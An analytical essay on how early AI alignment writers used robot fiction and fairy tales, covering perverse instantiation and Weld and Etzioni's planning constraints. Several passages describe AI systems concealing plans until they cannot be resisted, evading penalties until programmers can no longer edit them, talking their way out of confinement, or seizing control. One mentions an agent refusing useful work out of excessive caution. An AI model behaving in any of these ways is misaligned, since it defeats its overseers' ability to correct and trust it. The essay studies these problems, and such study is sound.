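# Robot Fiction as Evidence in Early AI Alignment Writing

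## Which stories and which problem are in dispute?

AI alignment is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence pursue the ends its makers intend. The people who began writing about it around 2000 kept meeting readers who knew the subject, or thought they did, from novels and films about robots. They used some of those stories as teaching aids and asked readers to disregard others. A dispute arose over whether an invented event can support any conclusion about real machines. It concerns a small group of stories published between 1942 and 1970 and the technical problem of a machine that carries out its instructions as stated but produces something its makers never wanted.

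Two authors and one organisation are central to the dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes how one might design a benevolent AI and how its psychology would probably differ from a human one. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he published *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the technical problem its name.

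### Perverse instantiation

*Superintelligence* concerns machines that greatly outperform the best human minds across many fields. Bostrom assumes that such a machine would have a final goal, one pursued for its own sake. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes the book's definition of perverse instantiation, in which the machine meets the stated criteria of its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers". This definition excludes machines that fail at their task or rebel, because the machine has to succeed by the standard its programmers wrote down.

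Bostrom's best-known example starts from the goal "make us smile". The programmers who choose it picture a machine that tells jokes. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes the outcome that Bostrom proposes instead: "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles." Everyone would then smile all the time, so the machine would have fully met its criterion. John Danaher, in a commentary for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), argues that the programmers don't rule out paralysis because human habits of thought keep them from considering it as a way to make anybody smile. A machine may lack those habits, in which case paralysis is the more efficient method.

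The obvious fix is to change the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The machine can then stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles, which produces the same fixed smiles. If the programmers ask instead for happiness, which is presumably why they wanted smiles, Bostrom's machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the brain.

In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom described the same example in stages. While the AI is weak, it makes its user smile by doing useful or amusing things, as intended. Once it becomes superintelligent, it finds that taking control of the world and wiring up people's faces would be a more effective way to make them smile. Good behaviour at the first stage is therefore poor evidence that the programmers chose the right goal. Bostrom called these "cartoon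 examples" and did not expect things to go wrong in these particular ways. His general point was that a powerful machine's objective should be defined to include everything people care about.

Many readers object that a machine clever enough to do all this would know what the programmers meant. Bostrom grants that it may well know, but its final goal is to make people smile, and nothing in that goal directs it to follow the programmers' intentions. Knowing those intentions is useful to it only as a means, for instance in pretending to share them. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, gives a similar example. An AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy starts by giving helpful answers and earning money. It neither misunderstands nor hates the sponsor, but once it thinks of using electrodes, it may conceal the idea until it is too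 strong for the sponsor to resist.

The word "intentions" is the weak spot in the definition. Wolf-Brenner points out that nobody can intend a solution they have not thought of, and that finding such solutions is a large part of what people want AI for. His example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times. Its programmers had not planned the move, but they had every reason to welcome it. If "violates the intentions" only meant "had not occurred to the programmers", move 37 would count as a perverse instantiation, which is absurd. A more sensible reading is that the makers would have refused the outcome if they had seen it beforehand. That reading counts paralysed faces as a perverse instantiation but excludes move 37. It is useful for fiction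 too, because robots in stories nearly always surprise their makers, and surprise alone does not show that a robot has violated its makers' intentions.

Wolf-Brenner also doubts that a machine deserves blame when its goal was vague, just as a friend does nothing wrong by making a ham sandwich for someone he doesn't know is a vegetarian. That seems right, but Bostrom's worry does not depend on blame, because a blameless machine can still produce a bad result, like a sandwich the vegetarian cannot eat.

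Other critics accept that the problem is coherent but question how likely it is. Danaher's commentary mentions Richard Loosemore's complaint that the argument assumes one style of AI system, which developers need not adopt. Agar expects machines to gain the ability to act in the world gradually, and thinks this gives people ample protection.

Two narrower terms explain why the problem tends to come back after a repair. Edge instantiation is the tendency of a strong optimiser (a system that searches for the highest-scoring option) to satisfy a goal at an extreme point that nobody had in mind. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* treats it as a special case of perverse instantiation. It uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that an optimiser will push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme if doing so improves what the goal measures.

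When Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem, suggested training an AI to produce human smiles by showing it pictures of smiling people, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fill space with molecular smiley faces. The goal depended on the number of smiles but not their size, so the AI would make each one as small as possible to produce the most. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, which is much closer to the robot stories, an AI that maximizes human safety reduces human freedom to zero.

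When its makers forbid one bad plan, an optimiser turns to the nearest unblocked strategy, the most similar plan that the rule does not cover. The switch from facial muscles to the brain region that controls them is a small example.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online alignment reference work Arbital, presents a longer story. An AI with the goal of human happiness tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from its score for giving people heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, so it sets out to invent a new one. They penalise any forcible drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. After the programmers block the last of these plans, the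 AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. By the time it thinks of altering human brains to make their own opiates, the programmers can no longer edit it.

The sequence depends on there being too many options for anyone to check. Banning the centre square works in noughts and crosses because a programmer can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical or trick that has the same effect as heroin. One commenter on the Arbital article replied that designers will probably never build a system that maximises one thing minus a list of exceptions, because the approach looks hopeless from the start. If so, the argument counts against a bad design but doesn't establish how common that design will be.

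### The stories

The most famous safety rules in fiction are the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov devised for the robots in his stories. They form a ranking:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not let one come to harm through inaction.
2. A robot must do what people tell it to do, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot "must protect its own existence", so long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two.

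Five works come up most often when people argue about fiction and AI risk.

- "Runaround" (1942), a short story by Asimov, states the Three Laws in full for the first time and follows a robot that gets stuck between an order and its own safety.
- "With Folded Hands" (1947), a novelette by Jack Williamson, describes robots that protect people so thoroughly that nothing remains for people to do.
- "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), also by Asimov, is about computers that manage the world economy and quietly take charge of humanity for its own good.
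- *Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones, gives an American defence computer irreversible control of nuclear weapons, which it then uses to impose its own rule.
- *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), directed by Joseph Sargent, is the film of Jones's novel.

The stories share a protective directive, an instruction to keep people safe, which the machine carries further than its makers wanted. Williamson's robots have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", Asimov's economic computers have the First Law, and Colossus must defend a country. "Runaround" fits this description badly, because its robot has an unusually strong drive to protect itself, and concern for a human in danger finally frees it. The story belongs in the group because it put into words the Laws that later writers on machine ethics often borrow or attack.

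The likeness to Bostrom's problem is easy to see. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes for one session of an online reading group on his book, calls perverse instantiation a very old idea, familiar from genies and King Midas, and names "With Folded Hands" as apparently an early application of it to AI. Yudkowsky's remark about safety and freedom could serve as a summary of Williamson's plot. The likeness may still be superficial. A fictional machine can do terrible things because it breaks down, or because its makers gave it a power that no one should have, but the story shows perverse instantiation only if the machine does them by meeting its stated goal.

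### Four jobs for a story

Much of the dispute comes from people using the same story for different purposes. A story can illustrate a point already argued, suggest a hypothesis, provide a counterexample to a general claim, or serve as evidence of what will happen. It has to meet a different standard for each purpose.

Bostrom's talk contains a clear case of illustration. He first argues in general terms that a powerful optimiser with a badly specified goal will produce results nobody wants. Then he reminds his audience of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. Without Midas, the argument would be just as strong, though harder to remember. It doesn't matter that Midas never lived, because an illustration only has to fit the point it illustrates.

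A story can start an inquiry by suggesting a hypothesis. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, the magazine's review of Bostrom's book, opens with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity destroyed its thinking machines ten thousand years ago because people felt that the machines controlled them. The reviewer then asks whether real people should permit intelligent machines. *Dune* raises the question, but the reasons for any answer have to come from elsewhere. Coming from a novel makes a hypothesis neither better nor worse. But because a machine that quietly works as intended makes a dull book, novelists suggest some hypotheses far more often than others.

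One possible exception is enough to refute a claim about every case. Suppose someone claims that a robot ordered to guard people from harm could never harm them. "With Folded Hands" describes robots that follow such an order and leave their owners with no life worth having. If the description is coherent, the claim is false. Williamson's invented physics does not weaken the counterexample, since the trouble comes from the order and not from the technology. But the story does not refute the weaker claim that such robots would usually be safe, because it contains no information about how often they would cause harm.

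Fictional evidence is an invented event that someone treats as if it had been observed and could support a conclusion about the real world. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, introduces Bostrom's book, half in jest, with what "we've learned from movies like Terminator and the Matrix", which is that an artificial intelligence will one day force humanity to fight for its survival. Screenwriters invented the wars in these films, so nobody learned this from them in the way one learns from an accident report.

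In practice, it is hard to separate using a story as an illustration from using it as evidence. Shortly before he told the Midas story, Bostrom urged his audience to think about AI abstractly and "not in terms of vivid Hollywood scenarios". The myth is consistent with that advice as long as it only illustrates his point. But a listener who became more convinced because Midas's daughter turned to gold used the myth as evidence, whatever Bostrom intended.

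## How did AI researchers use stories before 2000?

Between 1960 and 1994, several scientists used fairy tales, Asimov's Laws and computers from science fiction to discuss dangerous machines in academic and technical writing, though for different purposes.

### Wishes and literal-minded magic

The earliest to use stories was Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. As evidence, he cited real checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them.

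Wiener argued that a machine may act faster than its makers can understand what it is doing. An off switch is not enough, because the machine's owner also has to find out in time that something has gone wrong. Wiener compared an owner who doesn't find out to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position.

Wiener first argued his point about delay, then illustrated it with two examples. The first is the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The second, more ordinary example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have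 stopped production six months earlier.

He then extended the point from speed to meaning, observing that many tales assume that "the agencies of magic are literal-minded". In "The Monkey's Paw", a short story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes on a talisman for £200. A factory official soon tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. The father gets what he asked for in a way he would have refused had he foreseen it, so the story passes the test for perverse instantiation. Wiener's other example, the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, fits badly because the genie is hostile rather than literal-minded. It has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees it. Later arguments about genie tales often depend on this difference.

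Wiener came close to using the tales as evidence once, when he wrote that we should expect disasters "not merely in the world of fairy tales but in the real world". But the reason he gave involves no magic. He argued that when two very different agents work towards a common purpose without fully communicating what it is, the result will probably disappoint one of them. If the machine is also too fast to interrupt, people need to be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

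Wiener came closest to Bostrom's problem in an argument about nuclear war that uses no story. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, singles out this passage for its strong overlap with the site's discussions of AI risk.

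In 1984, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, returned to two of Wiener's tales in his afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge about a computer network. Minsky expected programming to disappear. People would describe what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and large programs that understood their intentions would write the code. He saw three risks in this.

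The first was self-deception. Someone who says "I know what I want, but I can't express it clearly" assumes that they have a single, consistent set of wishes and lack only the words for it. Minsky thought people's minds don't work that way. This problem is more basic than the one Wiener warned about, because Wiener assumed that we have a purpose we really desire and can compare the machine's purpose with it. If Minsky is right, that comparison may have no definite answer.

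Minsky's second risk was letting a servant choose its own means. The more methods the servant may use, the more ways an accident can happen, and the master may learn too late that the servant misread the goal, "perhaps even maliciously". Minsky gave Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw" as examples. As in Wiener's article, the general argument comes first and the tales make it memorable.

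The third and worst risk was a program that makes itself more and more powerful. Minsky thought people would be tempted to build one partly to save themselves the trouble of working out their own desires. Offered three wishes by a genie, he suggested, anyone would begin by asking it what they wanted most. He then wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such machines to put their own goals ahead of ours, and listed some possible motives:

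- to protect us from ourselves, as in "With Folded Hands";
- to protect us from an enemy we had not suspected, as in *Colossus*;
- to take over a mission for which the machine finds us inadequate, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*;
- to pursue ambitions of its own, as Minsky thought the Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, does.

The list is useful as a set of hypotheses, because a designer can ask whether a real system might acquire each motive. But it does not support the word "slightest". The four machines are invented, so a reader who takes them as proof that a tiny design error is enough is treating fiction as evidence.

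Minsky's summaries are also imprecise. In *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), his own variant of the afterword, HAL decides that people cannot properly appreciate the mission, which is different from finding them inadequate to it. The Mailman fits even less well, because it illustrates a different danger from the one for which Minsky cited it. Near the end of Vinge's novella, a character who has studied the Mailman's remains concludes that it was "only doing what he had been designed to do". A team at the US National Security Agency had written the program to protect computer systems, and the program was taking over the network to protect it from everyone, including its owners. Its directive was therefore protective, like that of Colossus.

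### Science fiction as a source of hypotheses

The British statistician I. J. Good credited science fiction with an idea without relying on any particular story. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks Good gave in 1962 and 1963, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

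The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* quotes the passage in full, including the two sentences that follow. Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He did not name a plot or draw a conclusion from one. The hypothesis came from fiction, but Good gave a separate argument for it that readers can check without reading a novel. Stories cannot settle the open question of whether each improvement in design ability makes the next one easier or harder to find.

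The idea also appeared outside fiction. According to a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, and Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean the point as a reason to stop, either.

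Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that human affairs after that point would be impossible to foresee. Although Vinge was himself a novelist, he replaced Good's remark about science fiction with an ellipsis. He did report that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had once placed the point where the future becomes unknowable millions of years ahead, but now kept reaching it in the near future.

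This is an observation about real novelists, so it isn't fictional evidence in the sense used here. It is still weak evidence. Novelists may find the near future hard to imagine because it will be very strange, or because they have all read the same speculations.

### Asimov's Laws as a design proposal

By the early 1990s computer scientists were treating the Three Laws as something people might try to build. Vinge considered using them to confine superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use such machines safely by holding them behind physical barriers or building rules into them. Vinge rejected the barriers with a thought experiment about a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Over some years of his own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

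Vinge equated the built-in rules with Asimov's Laws and argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them. He thought people would favour the more able and more dangerous machine because they compete in business, war and even art. He made a similar argument against legal bans on thinking machines, such as the one in *Dune*, saying that a ban merely ensures that somebody else builds the machine first.

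Vinge's argument relies on Asimov only for a familiar name for a type of design. His slightly later revision, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), confirms this by cutting the reference to Asimov and keeping the argument almost word for word.

The argument's first step is the most open to question, because Vinge offered it as an opinion and gave no example. It is partly right, since a rule removes options, and a machine with fewer options can never do better at its task than an equally skilled machine with more. But buyers want more than performance. A year later, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, predicted pressure in the opposite direction, saying that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Both pressures probably exist. A customer whose own files are at risk has good reason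 to prefer the safer machine, while an army racing a rival may not, particularly if the harm falls on other people.

Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems consultant, asked whether the Laws would work at all. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the engineering magazine *Computer* that he completed in January 1994, Clarke (1993) read the stories as a long thought experiment about a design for reliably controlling machines that act partly on their own. He classified the ways the design breaks down, and some of his findings are practical.

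In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, a human tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and tells another to serve it. The milk poisons the person who drinks it, although neither robot knowingly does harm. The First Law can therefore only forbid harm that a robot knows about. For an engineer, this means safety depends both on the rule and on what the machines can perceive and tell one another.

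Clarke also considered what happens when a human tells a robot to do nothing until it hears its name. A person would understand that the order does not apply in emergencies, but a literal robot would have to suspend most of its functions. Clarke pointed out that an attacker could then disable a robot security guard by telling it to wait. The First Law should override the order as soon as someone is in danger, but only if the robot is still monitoring its surroundings closely enough to detect the danger. Asimov does not seem to have explored this case, so it is Clarke's own extension of the thought experiment.

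Clarke also found that three laws are not enough to explain how the robots in the stories behave. He had to add several more, including laws that a robot may not act unless the Laws govern its actions, must perform the duties its makers programmed it to do, and may not help make a robot that is free of the Laws. Each addition is sensible, but with all of them the laws lose the simplicity that made the original three attractive.

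Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories disprove the idea they began with, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories do work as counterexamples to specific claims. The poisoned milk, for example, refutes the claim that people are safe so long as every robot obeys the First Law as far as it knows. But the stories cannot show that every set of rules would fail, because they cover only one set with a few variations. Asimov also chose the failures because they were interesting, and admitted to leaving "just enough ambiguity" in the rules to supply new plots. Elsewhere in the article, Clarke made the more careful claim that some of the weaknesses are probably inherent in any set of laws.

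### Turning "harm" into conditions on a plan

In *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni (1994) credited Asimov with the insight that an agent should put avoiding harm to people above obeying them, and tried to program that requirement. Engineers still use the First Law as a design brief. In April 2026, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026), in *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots*, presented work at Princeton on protecting robots against dual use, meaning the military use of civilian technology.

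Weld and Etzioni replaced Asimov's plots with more ordinary scenarios. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable files to do it. Both machines complete the task in a way their users would have rejected, so Weld and Etzioni were describing something very like perverse instantiation twenty years before Bostrom's book.

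They worked in classical planning, a standard AI method at the time. A planner starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The method assumes that the description is complete and correct, that only the agent changes the world, and that each action has exactly the effects listed.

Within this setting they defined two kinds of constraint. The first, dont-disturb, covers conditions that the agent must never make false. Let C be the condition, W₀ the world at the start, and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action. Let θ stand for any way of filling in the blanks in C with particular objects, such as a particular file. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the world on its left. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every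 θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Whatever satisfied condition C at the start must still satisfy it after every step. The agent does not have to fix anything that already violated C. For example, if C requires all of a user's files to be protected from readers and one is already readable, the agent may leave it alone. Such constraints therefore cannot contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

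The disk example uses a constraint to the effect that every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or". The planner, looking for ways to free disk space, considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before it adds the deletion to the plan, it compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint. Deletion makes the second half false, since paper.tex will no longer be a file, so the plan breaks the constraint unless the first half is true. The threat is therefore that paper.tex has no copy on tape. The planner has four possible responses:

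1. *Disavow* the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails, because paper.tex exists at the start.
2. *Confront* it, if the effect occurs only under some condition that the agent can prevent. This fails too, because deletion always removes the file.
3. *Evade* it, by making sure that the other half of the constraint holds. The planner can do this by adding a step that copies paper.tex to tape before the deletion.
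4. *Refuse* the action, and look for another way to free space.

If the planner evades, the finished plan is to copy the file to tape and then delete the original. The constraint holds at every stage because the file exists, a copy is on tape, or both. If there is no tape and no other way to free space, the agent has to refuse the order.

The second constraint, restore, covers conditions that the agent may upset for a while but should put right. It applies only to Wₙ, the world when the plan is finished, and it gives way to the user's goal G:

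if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The last part means the agent may leave the condition false if the goal requires it. Suppose a user asks the agent to print a compressed file, under a constraint to restore compression. The planner first plans to uncompress the file and print it. Since this would leave the file uncompressed, the planner then adds a clean-up goal, and the plan becomes uncompress, print, compress.

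Weld and Etzioni's planner ranks dont-disturb first, the user's goal second and restore third, and each rank overrides everything below it. The top two ranks copy the order of Asimov's first two Laws. Such a ranking raises a further difficulty when an agent has to reason about probabilities, but in this planner nothing is uncertain.

They considered giving the agent a numerical measure of harm instead. They decided against it because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs stops at the first one that reaches the goal and breaks no constraint. The safety check takes little computation, and the amount grows roughly with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the constraint. Stopping early also makes the planner less likely to push anything to an extreme, so edge instantiation is less of a danger than with a strong optimiser.

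The nearest unblocked strategy remains a danger. Suppose the softbot also has a command that empties a file without removing it. Using it on paper.tex would free disk space and satisfy the constraint, because the file would still exist, but the text its owner cares about would be gone. Neither definition mentions human beings, and somebody has to choose each condition and word it correctly, because the planner can't avoid a harm that nobody listed.

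Weld and Etzioni acknowledged most of the gaps and said they did not claim to have found the right way to formalise the First Law. Their method can miss a tidy plan, because a planner that has chosen a messy way to reach the goal does not go back and try a cleaner one. It also has no way to limit waste. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but finding the plan that breaks the fewest may again require searching through every possible plan. They said the most important assumptions to relax were complete information and an otherwise unchanging world.

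In "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had the most trouble with the clause about inaction in Asimov's law. They suggested labelling each constraint with the agents it covers, so that a robot could guard against harm done by a particular user, or by everyone. But because the robot would not know what those people were trying to do, it might tidy a kitchen while somebody was still cooking. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

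## What did the first Friendly AI writers take from robot fiction, and what did they reject?

In the late 1990s, mailing-list discussions of AI's future often started from Asimov's Laws. In July 1999 one list member complained about a new flatmate who thought the Laws settled how to make machines benevolent, and asked where the more hopeful designs were. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: benevolent or disinterested AIs*, pointed to his own draft design. That November another member said that Yudkowsky's arguments against the Laws had convinced him. Finlayson (1999), in *Re: Asimov Laws*, replied that the Laws seemed well-founded and that he saw no reason not to build them deeply into machines, but he promised to read the arguments.

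Finlayson wanted to use Asimov's Laws as a design, but the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg saw them as a good illustration of how designs go wrong. In *Re: The AI revolution* (1998), Sandberg wrote that Asimov's greatest success was to show that three simple and logical rules could produce complex and unexpected results.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) rejected Asimov's Laws as a design, along with most of what films had led people to expect of intelligent machines. He used "Friendly AI" to mean both AI that benefits humans without harming them and the study of how to build it.

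### Rebellion as a human adaptation

Yudkowsky's main complaint about fictional machines was that they have human minds. People's instincts for predicting other minds evolved when the only intelligent beings they met were human. Nothing limits these instincts to people, Yudkowsky argued, so readers apply them to machines without noticing.

Yudkowsky thought the human urge to rebel was a complex functional adaptation, a trait made of several parts that work together. Evolution builds such a trait slowly, because a new part often helps only once the earlier parts are common. For millions of years, politics within the tribe helped decide who got food and mates, so humans evolved emotions that make them notice exploitation, resent low status and try to replace the chief when they see a chance. Source code has no such history, so he thought a complex instinct would almost certainly not appear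 in it by itself.

Yudkowsky explained the villain's self-justifying speech with an invented scene in which four equally able people want to become chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks, so nobody has a reason to back him. The second wants the perks and lies about it, but people are good at spotting liars. The third wants to serve the tribe and accurately expects to do as well as anyone else, so he has nothing special to promise. The fourth also wants to serve, and honestly but wrongly believes that he will do far better than the others. This self-deceived candidate wins. Over many generations, this favours people who sincerely believe that they seek power for everyone's good. Yudkowsky argued that an AI without that history has no more reason to bias its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of a tadpole.

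He thought that even retaliation needs an explanation. Suppose someone who hates technology removes a gigabyte of memory from an AI that controls a city's traffic. The AI would register that it had less memory for modelling congestion. To think of revenge, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt the AI itself, rather than its memory or the city's traffic. It would need a concept of opposition, which it might learn from chess, and a reason to expect that hurting the attacker would help. People skip these steps because they have a reflex to retaliate that benefited their ancestors.

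Yudkowsky did not conclude that machines would be safe. In a footnote he described a traffic controller that values fast traffic for its own sake and starts running over pedestrians to speed it up. The controller is not acting out of hostility; nothing in its goals counts running people over as bad. Bostrom's book, published thirteen years later, calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation.

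The evolutionary argument works well against the idea that resentment builds up in any sufficiently clever servant, but it is less reliable as a prediction of what machines will do. Yudkowsky guaranteed that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not give a speech about humans having had their time. But he also held that an AI will do whatever serves its goals, whether or not it has an instinct to do so, and a speech that persuades some people to stand aside might serve those goals very well.

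He also argued that human traits would not arise by accident in the code and that artificial evolution would be unlikely to reproduce them. Modern language models acquire human habits differently, by learning to predict text that humans wrote. That text includes many aggrieved speeches, so the models can produce them too.

### Film clichés and the adversarial attitude

Evil Hollywood AI was Yudkowsky's label for screen machines with human resentment, pride and a taste for speeches. His book includes a half-joking list of clichés about AIs in films, among them:

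- Every AI understands spoken English, however primitive it is. One that disastrously misreads its orders still never needs help with the grammar.
- AIs know nothing about tears or laughter, always ask about them, and never understand the answer.
- AIs share people's less obvious social emotions, such as the desire to win an argument, so the evil ones feel a need to justify themselves.
- A good AI that turns evil instantly acquires every negative emotion. An evil one that turns good acquires the full human set gradually.
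- An AI that does not react to thousands of deaths feels remorse when it kills its creator.
- AIs think at human speed except on stereotypically intellectual tasks, which they finish instantly. A terrible realisation therefore takes just long enough for the audience to watch.

Yudkowsky called two other clichés fairly realistic. One is that a spaceship's computer can beat any of the crew at chess. He reasoned that a decent AI would need far more computing power than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The other is that a newborn AI can take over the whole global computer network in five minutes, because humans are bad at network security. Poor security makes it plausible that an AI would find many weaknesses to exploit, but it does not support the figure of five minutes. Still, he judged each cliché by an argument about minds or computers and gave no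 weight, for or against, to its having come from a film.

He thought films did harm by spreading what he called the adversarial attitude, the expectation that an AI will turn hostile in the ways a human might. Designers with this attitude try to control the AI with layers of safeguards and fear any improvement in it.

Yudkowsky expected this to fail for a practical reason. If designers force on an AI a rule that conflicts with the rest of its thinking, they will need an inhibition to stop it removing the rule, something to protect that inhibition, and further blocks whenever the AI thinks of a new way around the rule. They will soon have to treat every gain in its intelligence as a threat. The programmers in Arbital's story about heroin faced much the same problem.

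Yudkowsky proposed instead to give the AI the reasons behind its makers' wishes, so that it would want to be friendly and would want sensible safeguards too. For example, a friendly AI would help guard against radiation flipping a bit in its code, because it would know that this might produce a mind it would disapprove of. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. That depends on the AI's power. Yudkowsky assumed, as a precaution, that nobody could restrain it by force, but people may be able to switch off a weaker machine even after it stops wanting to be friendly.

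Yudkowsky's glossary names *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* as films that spread the adversarial attitude, but he offered little evidence for this. He reported that every proposal he had heard for making some feature of AI compulsory involved something supposedly unbreakable, and predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be completely unworkable. This may show that the attitude was common, but not where people got it. His own theory suggests another source. If humans evolved to suspect rivals of plotting against them, the same instinct could produce both the fear and the films, and more accurate films would do little to change the attitude.

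### Asimov's Laws as a literary device

In his glossary, Yudkowsky dismissed Asimov's Laws as "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device, nothing more". He wrote that controlling an AI with them would be like building a starship with the warp drive from *Star Trek*. He objected that decisions come from thoughts, which a programmer cannot specify as rules, and that the Laws are meant to control an unfriendly will when the real task is to create a friendly one.

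The claim about thoughts is true of only some machines. Weld and Etzioni's planner obeyed a written rule about files, but only in a small, completely described world. A general AI would have to apply words such as "harm" to situations that nobody had listed. *Asimov Laws* (2004), a glossary entry from the website Accelerating Future, explains this difficulty more clearly than Yudkowsky did. The Laws look simple because people already understand the words, and this hides the vast complexity that a real AI would need even to approximate them.

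The objection about an unfriendly will is limited in the same way, because it applies only to a mind that already has its own goals and wants to be rid of the rules. The planner has only the goal and constraints in its program, so there is no opposing will for the rules to restrain.

### The fiction he recommended

Yudkowsky did not object to fiction itself. In an appendix he recommended ten books for their Friendly AI plot elements, usually with a very short note. For Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he pointed to the first seven pages. He thought Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, about a community of people who live as software, was useful mainly for getting readers used to a strange future. He noted the "very strange humor" of Stanislaw Lem's *Cyberiad* and listed James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* without a note. He praised Greg Bear's *Queen of Angels* and Terry Pratchett's *Feet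 of Clay* for their heartwarming plots about an AI called Jane and a golem called Dorfl.

Yudkowsky made the most use of *Feet of Clay*. Dorfl, a golem, is a made creature that follows its maker's instructions, including a rule that a golem must have a master. In a passage Yudkowsky quoted at length, the words of these instructions break apart and Dorfl finds that he owns himself, so he can no longer excuse anything by saying he had orders. Yudkowsky took his slogan from the scene, replacing "Thou Shalt Not" with "I Will Not". He had already argued that a friendly will is safer than obedience to rules. The scene illustrates this idea but gives no reason to think anyone could build such a will.

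The list contains nothing by Asimov or Williamson and omits *Colossus*. Two of the notes do use Asimov's name as a term for mental compulsion, one for a computer in novels by Jack Chalker and the other for mind control of humans in Egan's *Quarantine*. Yudkowsky wrote a message about *Colossus* in the same year, so he knew of it. He gave no reason for the omissions. As a result, his readers missed the best-known stories about a protective directive, even though these resemble his murderous traffic controller more closely than Dorfl does.

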